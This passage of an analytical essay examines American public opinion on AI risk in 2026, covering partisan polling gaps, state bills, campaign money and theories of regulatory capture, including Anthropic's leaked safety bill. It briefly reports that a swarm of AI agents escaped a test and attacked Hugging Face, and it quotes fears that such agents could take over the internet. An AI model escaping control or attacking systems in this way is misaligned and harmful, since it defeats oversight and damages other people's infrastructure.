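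Newer work only partly fills the gap. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot study with 42 well-informed participants, the estimated chance that the United States and China would at some point jointly pause AI development was 13% without a story about an AI-driven conflict and 19% with one. As in the Musk result, a vivid account of where a race might lead seems to make cooperation more attractive or more credible, but 42 people are too few to rely on. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries chose between imaginary sets of rules that differed in several respects at once. On average, respondents in every country, including China and the United States, preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. Years of talk about a race had not reversed that preference, although the study did not test whether such talk had weakened it.

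## Polarisation: when views on AI risk follow party lines

A national average can hide a division. In Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, average opinion hardly changed while people with different values moved apart. The same could happen with AI, and it became more likely in September 2026, when President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax and accused Democrats of promoting it. If Americans judge such warnings by the party of whoever repeats them, new evidence will persuade fewer people, whether it suggests the danger is larger or smaller.

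### Opinion, sorting and dislike

The simplest measure of polarised opinion is the percentage-point gap between the parties' answers to the same question, tracked over several years. The gap has to be read alongside the percentages themselves, because a 20-point gap could mean 60% against 40%, where the two majorities disagree, or 90% against 70%, where they agree. The gap can also widen without anyone changing their mind about AI, for example if Republicans who fear AI leave the party. To tell whether people have changed their views or their party, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly.

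Opinions on separate issues are sorted when one of them, or a party label, predicts the rest. Researchers measure sorting by the correlation between people's answers to different questions. In a sorted public, few people would want a pause in AI development, welcome a data centre for its jobs, and also support selling chips to China. The 2019 survey experiment on relations with China found little sorting, since people's support for military AI barely predicted their support for cooperation.

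Polarisation can also mean dislike between groups. Political scientists measure this with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), or by asking whether they would mind if a son or daughter married a supporter of the other party. In 1960, about 5% of Americans said they would mind. Shanto Iyengar and his colleagues found that about half of Republicans and a third of Democrats said so in response to a similar question in 2010. Dislike matters for AI because people who despise a party may reject a warning as soon as that party's politicians repeat it, even if they would have believed it from an engineer.

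Nearly all the published figures on AI from 2026 measure gaps in opinion at a single moment, so they provide little evidence about partisan sorting and even less about dislike between parties.

### How a new issue becomes partisan

AI was not initially a partisan issue in American legislatures. State legislators introduced nearly 150 bills on it between 2019 and 2022, and some won strong bipartisan support. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) try to explain this early agreement and why it weakened. They surveyed state legislators in the winter of 2021–22 and followed four cases of AI regulation through committee hearings, floor debates and votes.

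In the survey, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and 65% of all respondents wanted to start regulating immediately. The parties may agree less than these figures suggest. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators and only 129 offices replied, about 43 of them Democratic. A sample this small could easily miss a true 15-point difference between the parties, and the people who answered may have been unusually interested in AI. The large differences the survey found are more reliable.

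Jacobson and colleagues trace those differences to four triggers, one of which is how the problem is defined. Legislators from both parties responded to worries about privacy and secrecy, but talk of racial bias revived their older disputes about race. In 2021 supporters of a Colorado bill on insurers' use of AI presented it as protection against discrimination, and it passed on a party-line vote.

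The choice of policy tool can have the same effect. Formal regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. In 2019 the Illinois legislature passed a law, with votes from both parties, requiring employers who use AI to review video interviews to tell applicants and get their consent. Two years later an amendment required employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires if they relied only on AI to decide whom to interview in person. A small bloc of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it carried no penalties.

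People and organisations with an interest in a bill also give legislators partisan cues. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a source of advice. In the Colorado insurance debate, ten insurance associations were on one side and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups were on the other, and no academic testified. When the same legislature restricted facial recognition in schools and policing a year later, six academics spoke or wrote in favour, only two witnesses opposed the bill, and some Republicans voted for it. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the academics helped. They may have, but the second bill also dealt with public agencies instead of private firms, and people in law enforcement disagreed about it. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations.

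The remaining trigger is the policy area people attach AI to. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For self-driving vehicles, the figures were 28% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans. Because AI affects many policy areas, its advocates and critics can often choose the one where they expect the least resistance. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping".

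### A bill in Idaho

All four triggers were present in the debate over Idaho's House Bill 118 of 2019. Some American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial if released. Reformers hoped these estimates could replace cash bail, which requires defendants to put up money for their release. Chaney, a Republican representative, sponsored the bill, which would have required anyone using the software to show that it was free of bias. The bill would also have made the documents behind the software public, with no exception for trade secrets.

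In committee, supporters of the bill argued that risk scores could let racial bias into the courtroom. Another representative replied that no such bias existed. Mark Manweiler, who spoke for the state's criminal defence lawyers, objected instead that cash bail was already unfair to the poor, and that a bill against a theoretical problem with algorithms would delay fixing that real problem.

Chaney and his allies then changed their argument, objecting that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. Jeff Clayton, the director of the American Bail Coalition, told the committee that transparency was worth having whether or not anyone could solve the problem of racial bias. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over an algorithm that Idaho had used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.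 Her example helped legislators see the bill less as a crime measure and more as one about government technology, which worried them.

The committee passed the bill by a narrow margin. Chaney then agreed to amend it. The final version, which dropped the proof of fairness but kept public access to the documents, passed unanimously.

Clayton had a commercial reason to help, because his coalition represents companies that insure bail and lose business when courts release people without it. Republicans therefore heard the case for regulation from an established industry, which made it easier to accept. Republicans also controlled the legislature by a wide margin, so the unanimous vote is weaker evidence of compromise between the parties than it would be in an evenly divided state.

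The bill passed partly because it came to require less. It lets a defendant find out how the software works but does not require anyone to show that its scores are fair. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement of this kind may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a weak rule as a first step and Republicans accept it hoping that no further steps will follow. Illinois fits that description well. All four cases ended in laws, so they cannot show how often the same triggers stopped a bill altogether.

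Voters may divide simply because they expect different people to gain and lose from AI. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how they thought AI would affect consumers and workers, and grouped them by the pattern of their answers. A significant portion expected AI to harm consumers and to replace workers' skills instead of complementing them. Such beliefs predicted support for policies that delay job losses over those that help workers adapt, and they divided people along existing party lines. The survey cannot establish whether people choose a party that fits their beliefs about AI or take those beliefs from their party. Either way, Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division.

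### September and October 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone within the decade, and that senior staff sounded calmer in the press than in private. He thought a temporary ban on improving the models might be necessary. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million.

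On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay arguing for slower development. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he feared a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Elon Musk also called for more caution.

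Trump answered on 14 September with six posts. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He compared the warnings to those about climate change and to the investigation of his links with Russia, both of which he also calls hoaxes. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* adds that he treated concern about data centres as part of the same Democratic campaign. Basu (2026), in Axios's *I am the Hoax Buster*, described this as recasting the debate in personal terms. The comparison with climate change was also a strong partisan cue, because the parties were already far apart on that subject.

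In one of the posts, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a criticism of their business sense, but the same observation could count in the executives' favour, as it did for Altman when he signed the extinction statement.

Members of the administration also attacked effective altruism. Texas Public Radio quotes a Defense Department post that began "Americanism, not effective altruism". The post presented a dispute about technology as a test of national loyalty, which is an effective way to make people choose a side before they consider the evidence.

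The sides did not follow party lines, though. In the same month, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, appeared at a conference in Washington with Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, to demand restrictions on AI. They agreed that AI was dangerous and needed restraint, but disagreed sharply about China. Sanders called for an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, which Bannon wanted to shut out.

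Trump met several technology leaders at the White House that month and said they had signed a "constitution" under which they would police themselves. Such a voluntary accord gave him a way to respond to public concern without accepting regulation.

### The campaign money

The largest spenders on AI in the 2026 elections also worked in both parties. They used super PACs, funds that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the network backed by Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, started in August 2025. It has a branch for each party and a nonprofit arm that can run ads on political issues without naming its donors. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded its rival, Public First, which favours stricter rules and also has a branch for each party.

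The two networks spent 50.7 million dollars in the primaries, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), which draws on The Intercept's analysis of federal records. Over 21 million of that went into one Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores was running. Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI safety law, was Leading the Future's first target. Its network spent about 8.2 million dollars against him, and Public First spent about 13.2 million for him. He lost in June by roughly four points.

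Leading the Future could call this a victory, but the winner also had the backing of the state's governor and a separate 10-million-dollar fund. Many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as an opponent of the AI industry. Both networks then spent much less on the general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent 7.4 million dollars on it, with 34 million still in hand, and Public First had spent 1.1 million. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

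According to The Intercept, the networks pulled back because they saw how much the public disliked data centres and AI itself. That is plausible, although they may also have preferred to influence primaries, which decide who wins safe seats. Either way, the biggest fight was between Democrats. Money had made AI a campaign issue, but not yet one that divided the parties. HR NEWS also notes that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide their votes, which limits what either party could gain by taking a clear position.

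### How far apart the parties are

Two polls give the most detailed picture of opinion that autumn. The research firm Public First (not the political network of the same name) surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, as Trump was posting. The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the results by how people voted in 2024. ABC News, The Washington Post and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* carries ABC's account. The table also includes one result from a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for caution. Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes that poll.

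| Share who agree | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17%* | 17%* | 0 | The Blaze |
| The government should review the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | 12 | Miami Herald |
| High risk that people lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 | The Pulse of NH |
| Developers should pause AI to reduce the risk | 58%* | 44%* | 14 | The Blaze |
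| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | The Pulse of NH |
| Oppose a data centre in their own community | 81% | 58% | 23 | The Pulse of NH |
| The federal government does too little to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 | The Pulse of NH |

*People who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, not members of a party.

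Differences of a few points between rows mean little, because each party's sample is much smaller than the full sample. The zero in the first row means that equal shares of Harris and Trump voters chose the most alarming answer, but Harris voters were somewhat more worried overall. Among Harris voters, 26% chose the next answer, a "significant" risk, compared with 17% of Trump voters. In total, 72% of Harris voters and 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

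Americans divide by party over some of AI's dangers as well as some of the remedies. The widest gap in the table concerns a danger, inequality, and one of the narrowest concerns a remedy, review before release, although Politico's figures show a larger gap on a pause than on destruction. The legislators' debates help explain these results. Inequality and the amount of federal regulation were partisan subjects long before AI, and people seem to bring their existing views with them, whereas losing the ability to think for oneself was not a partisan subject.

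Survey questions also differ in whether they mention a trade-off. In an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Such goals are easy to support because the question doesn't mention anything people would have to give up. When the pollsters asked about speed, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast.

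Yet some remedies kept their support even when the question mentioned a drawback. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% did not. Those totals leave little room for a party split. If Republicans make up 30% of adults, then even if every opponent was a Republican, only 30% of Republicans would have opposed the standards.

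### When the question mentions China

Answers also change when a question mentions a rival country, especially among Republicans. In May 2026 Politico asked Trump's voters to choose between making AI safe, even if China developed it faster, and beating China with fewer safeguards. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that 54% of those who did not identify with his MAGA movement chose safety, while those who identified with it split evenly, 42% to 42%. The September poll showed a similar pattern. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep a lead over China and other countries, although 63% of all respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

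But mentioning competition does not always divide people. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between "a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75% of voters in each party chose the careful approach. That option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so voters hostile to China could readily choose it. The 2026 question required such voters to accept that China might pull ahead.

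A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026 mentioned the rest of the world but not China. In that poll, 73% of respondents said safe and responsible development mattered more, and 23% said staying ahead did, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Advocates on either side can therefore find a poll that seems to settle whether Americans want to race. To judge such a poll, readers need to know what trade-off it offered respondents.

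### Is this polarisation?

Even the larger partisan gaps on AI are modest by American standards, and much smaller than the gap over Trump's handling of it. Among the same respondents to the ABC poll, 80% of MAGA Republicans, who make up about six in ten of the party, approved of his handling of AI, as did 49% of other Republicans. That is about 68% of Republicans overall. Since 92% of Democrats disapproved, the gap was about 60 points, twice the gap on inequality and nearly four times the gap on extinction.

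Majorities in both parties agreed on several of the most important questions. Most Republicans and most Democrats thought the government did too little to regulate AI, and most in both parties opposed a data centre near their homes. About half of Americans in the ABC poll trusted neither party to handle AI, and the rest favoured Democrats only slightly, by 26% to 19%. In the AP-NORC survey, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped than the other to handle AI.

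Age sometimes divided views on AI more than party did. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), from February and March, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans gave negative answers about AI, a gap of 7 points. The gap between people under 30 (53%) and those aged 65 or over (32%) was 21 points.

The trend is more worrying than the current figures. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 70% of Trump's voters thought AI threatened humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's (Gizmodo, *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*). A Fox News poll that month found that 70% of Trump's voters supported federal regulation of AI, compared with 82% of Biden's. Trump's voters were therefore more likely to see AI as a threat but less likely to support regulating it, which is hard to explain if people base their policy views only on their fears.

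By September 2026, Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to see AI as dangerous. The change seems to have begun well before the "hoax" posts. Republicans had been more likely than Democrats since 2021 to feel more concerned than excited about AI, but a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025 found the parties level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). Around the start of June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Four months later, the AP-NORC survey found a gap of more than 20 points on a similar question.

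Republicans may have followed Trump, which would fit the timing of the latest change. But YouGov and AP-NORC used different samples and wording, which could account for part of the increase. Supporters of a president may also worry less about any technology his government promotes, whatever he posts about it. Asking the same people the same question before and after 14 September could distinguish these explanations much better than comparing results from different pollsters. The evidence so far supports a real movement towards party lines, but its size and cause are uncertain.

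Other countries give some reason to think that the American pattern is not inevitable. The Canadians in Borwein and colleagues' survey have a different party system, but the survey still linked beliefs about who wins and loses from AI to partisan divisions, so American politicians are probably not the only source of such divisions. Still, a possible division need not become a fight over every law. In March 2024 the European Parliament passed the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Act imposes binding duties and heavy fines, and formal regulation of this kind split American state legislators. The centre-left and centre-right in the European Parliament often pass laws together, so the vote partly reflected this habit as well as members' views of AI.

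## Capture: when a debate comes to serve one interest

Money can distort a debate as easily as party loyalty can. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes the phrase with approval. A year later The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* accused a circle of philanthropists and researchers of engineering the public alarm about AI. Critics on the left say that the whole industry has captured the governments that should control it. These accusers borrow the term "capture" from economics, where it has a fairly strict meaning.

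### Regulatory capture

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the theory its classic form in 1971. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and have it designed for their own benefit. Established firms can profit from strict rules that keep competitors out. Each firm has a lot to gain from such a rule, while each customer loses too little to organise against it. An often-cited example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which American airlines could fly which routes. Between 1938 and the late 1970s, it let in no new major airlines.

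In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard. Wallach explains in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* that they call regulation captured only if it repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry intended and caused this. A critic must therefore say what the public interest was, show that regulators abandoned it, and trace their choice to something the industry did. Carpenter and Moss admit in a footnote that probably no case meets this standard without controversy, though the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s comes closest. They also recognise "corrosive capture", in which an industry weakens rules instead of acquiring them.

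Wallach distrusts the concept even in this careful form. Someone who calls an agency captured no longer has to explain why its policy is bad, because anyone who defends the policy looks like a tool of special interests. Some of the book's own cases support him. The agency that regulated offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 looks plainly captured, since its officials had taken bribes and lavish gifts, but one contributor found that its preference for energy production had broad public support. A company's selfish reasons for wanting a rule also don't make the rule bad. In the 2000s the cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied for federal regulation of tobacco, and Wallach thinks it hoped to hold back new competitors, but the regulation might still have left smokers better off.

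### Cultural capture

In 1992 a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank, claiming that the late fees on her credit card broke California law. While the case was in court, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that Citibank's late fees had to follow only the rules of South Dakota, where it had based its card business because the rules were lenient. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Smiley lost.

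Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asks why American regulators so often sided with the banks in the years before the crash of 2007–08. Bribery and the hope of a well-paid banking job explain only part of it. Kwak suggests that many officials sincerely came to see the world as bankers did. He calls this cultural capture, because it works through unstated, shared assumptions, and he describes three ways it happens.

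One source of capture is group identity. People trust those they regard as their own kind, even when the group was formed by chance. Trainee officers in the Swiss army who were randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than those in other platoons. When staff from a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution in 2010, an executive mistook an employee of the institution's existing regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

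Status is another route to capture. People defer to and imitate those of higher status, even when that status is irrelevant to the question. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars" based on a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

The last is personal relationships. Officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see regularly, such as former colleagues or the parents of their children's schoolmates. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so officials often heard the banks' case from people they knew.

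None of these routes requires a profit motive. Kwak notes that people with strong views about protecting nature seek jobs at the Environmental Protection Agency, and that some critics think environmental groups have captured the agency. AI researchers who attend the same conferences and depend on the same donor could influence officials, and each other, in these ways too.

*Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that bias regulators towards the outlook of those they regulate and marginalise other viewpoints. The research is scattered, and the review condensed seven descriptions and ten proposed mechanisms into five concepts (closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks). It also lists 33 kinds of behaviour that researchers could look for. This list should help because researchers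 cannot observe an unconscious bias, but they can find out whom an official meets and whose objections go unanswered. Neither the concepts nor the list shows how common cultural capture is.

### Telling capture from conviction

Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. A regulator who sides with the banks may have weighed the arguments and found the banks' better. Citibank had a respectable case, since a bank that doesn't have to follow fifty states' fee limits may be able to offer cheaper credit. A disaster doesn't prove that a policy was foolish either, because sensible gambles sometimes fail. Social influence mostly makes people readier to accept beliefs that are already plausible, so an innocent explanation is nearly always available.

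Still, the answers to a few questions can make capture more or less likely:

- Would the view survive a change of funder? It probably would if the speaker held it before the money arrived, or if people with no such interest have reached it too.
- Has the speaker ever taken a position that cost the funder or employer something?
- Do informed critics get a hearing, and do their objections ever change anything?
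- Can outsiders see who is paying?
- Did the outcome harm the public, judged by what people could have known at the time?

A formal right to comment does little to ensure that critics are heard. In 2003 the regulator from the Smiley case proposed to override more state banking laws and received over 2,700 letters. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan. The regulator made some changes but did not change its position on the main point.

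Asking whether a speaker would say the same thing under another funder is not enough to detect capture. A company or foundation can seek out people who already agree with it and pay them to speak more often. None of them has sold an opinion, yet the public hears that opinion more than it otherwise would. Critics therefore have to ask how funding affects the whole range of voices in a debate, as well as the individual ones. They also have to show that the outcome harmed the public, because every side in a democracy tries to exert influence, and influence without that harm is not capture.

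### What researchers have found about AI companies

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and advocacy groups, most of them American. They asked how companies were influencing American policy on general-purpose AI. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts named each of six methods as important.

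| Method | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that also depend on companies for computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of the data used to train a model |
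| Status | 7 | Legislators' wish to be close to a celebrated chief executive |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to fund candidates who share its views |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American policy. They most feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed Stigler's scenario, in which companies use regulation against competitors, and one of them thought it hardly applied when a single training run might cost a billion dollars. Nobody suggested that officials had come to identify with AI companies, as Kwak described financial regulators doing with banks, perhaps because there were few AI regulators.

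These are the opinions of a small group, which Wei and colleagues recruited partly through people they knew. They invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, so no one from those companies could dispute the account. The interviewer also showed participants a list of methods before asking which mattered, and a list makes it easy to agree that something on it is important. Because the list covered only methods used by industry, the study could not detect capture by a foundation.

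In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances. The most frequent categories were attempts to shape public discussion and ways of evading existing law. In 49 articles they also found arguments that they thought served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

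The number is less informative than it looks. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection of articles about regulation and capture that the researchers and their colleagues had built up. The other 75 were Reuters reports, filtered for relevance, from the months around three international AI summits. The first group yielded about 3.2 instances per article and the second about 2.3. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the collected articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, overlapped in part on 44, and had nothing in common on 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which does not show that another team would reach the same answers.

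The coders were also looking for capture and defined it broadly. A company that breaks privacy law counts as an instance, although lawbreaking is not influence over the law. So does an executive who complains of unfair rules, whether or not the rules are unfair. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what effect the mechanisms had on regulation. Their catalogue is a useful guide to what to investigate, but it does not establish any case of capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition.

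The evidence on academic and media capture also shows companies' access more clearly than their effect. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of The New York Times in which technology companies supplied 67% of the quotations about AI and civil society groups 6%. Companies clearly get a hearing, but a reporter may quote a company to challenge it, and the count doesn't separate out those cases. In universities, one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled asking a small circle of corporate critics at an AI ethics conference how many had ever had ties to Google DeepMind, and a large share had. The ties had evidently not silenced these critics, although they may have softened what some of them wrote.

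### Manufactured doubt

An industry can also capture a debate by keeping it open. In December 1953 the heads of the American tobacco companies met in New York to discuss new studies that linked cigarettes to cancer. On the advice of a public relations firm, they set up a research committee. It paid real scientists, many of whom studied other possible causes of disease, while the companies told the public that the question remained unsettled. In 1969 an executive at one of the companies wrote, "Doubt is our product." Historians call this tactic manufactured doubt. The companies could make a nearly settled question look undecided by funding enough research in other directions, without anyone faking a result.

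The computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell see a similar danger in calls to wait for stronger evidence about AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they argue that such calls helped delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels and could do the same for AI. The available evidence is also lopsided, because companies hold much of it and choose what to publish, and unprecedented dangers have left no data. A government that refuses to act until it has stronger evidence therefore gives companies a reason not to collect it. Casper and his co-authors want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as registers of powerful models, incident reports, access for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers.

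The obvious reply is that acting without evidence can do harm too. Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, are among the largest funders of AI safety work. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, she says that early accidents led the United States to regulate nuclear power "essentially... out of existence", which held back progress on climate change. She concludes that thoughtful rules at the start could have prevented the accidents. Someone who fears hasty regulation could instead conclude from the same history that rules made in fright can do lasting damage.

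The comparison with tobacco can be unfair as well. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, his committee could draw on some 7,000 articles. Nobody has a comparable body of evidence that AI will cause extinction, so a person who asks for more may just be unconvinced. It helps to ask whether that person supports measures that would supply the missing evidence. A company that calls the evidence thin and also opposes incident reports is asking for proof while making it harder to obtain. A small firm might still object to the paperwork in good faith, but that objection is about who should have to report.

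### Do AI companies spread fear to win favourable rules?

In May 2025 Sacks called worries about superintelligence and job losses legitimate, but said that Anthropic inflated them beyond the evidence and must have an agenda. By August 2026 he was attacking a plan for tests before release, which he attributed to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that it would become "pure regulatory capture". His argument applies Stigler's theory to a new industry. Wei and colleagues had already questioned the sincerity of companies and investors whose accusations of capture suit their own interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist and has his own reasons to prefer light rules, though he could still be right about Anthropic.

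On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices, giving outsiders a rare chance to compare the accusation with what the company had asked for. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than a billion dollars in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident disclosed by the leading companies had caused harm on that scale, although the bill's test is based on risk, not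 past damage.

The bill would require outside evaluators to examine each developer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, so evaluators might compete to be the least demanding. A judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the bill does not mention the harm of leaving the model in use. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

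A company that wanted a regulator to shut out its rivals would not design one that needs a judge's permission to stop anything, so the bill is hardly the licensing queue that Sacks predicted. The June framework behind it would also exempt small competitors, because it covers only developers of very large models that earn more than 500 million dollars a year from AI or spend more than a billion on research. Sacks nevertheless complained that the draft set a lower threshold for advanced models and could catch much of Silicon Valley, including start-ups, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). If self-interest shaped the draft, it looks more like corrosive capture, with mild duties, one national rulebook and little danger that the government could halt Anthropic's products. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming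 threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic feared the abuse of emergency powers. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought the bill was weaker than its main rival, the FRONTIER Act, but "pretty reasonable". Bullock said that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. Anthropic had reason to fear this, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also by thezvi, reproduces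 a similar defence by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. He said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed a guard against abuse, and that the damage thresholds came from Californian law. The draft also went further than earlier proposals in letting a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

Anthropic would probably have the same fears if its funder changed. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, five years before he helped to found the company, and Bengio and Hinton share his worries without his stake. Anthropic's choice of remedy is more suspect. It is harder to say whether the company has supported rules at its own expense. In 2025 it backed a Californian law that requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety policies and report serious incidents within 15 days (The Decoder, *Anthropic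 supports California's AI law*). The law imposes real duties, but one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees observed that large companies may like rules that codify what they already do.

thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, offers another argument for sincerity. He says that AI companies, Anthropic in particular, discourage their staff from discussing extinction in public, which would make no sense if talk of extinction were marketing. It is a fair point against the crudest version of the charge. A company might still want to issue warnings on its own terms, however, with its chief executive as the reassuring figure who has the problem in hand.

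Critics got a quick hearing, but only because of the leak. Within two days of it, Cimino had conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also said the company would look again at the thresholds and the rules for evaluators. Anthropic had tried to influence the law but had not captured it as of early December, when Congress had passed neither the draft nor any rival to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November Representative Lori Trahan, from the sponsors' side of the FRONTIER Act, moved the other way by publishing a revised outline under which stronger state laws would survive.

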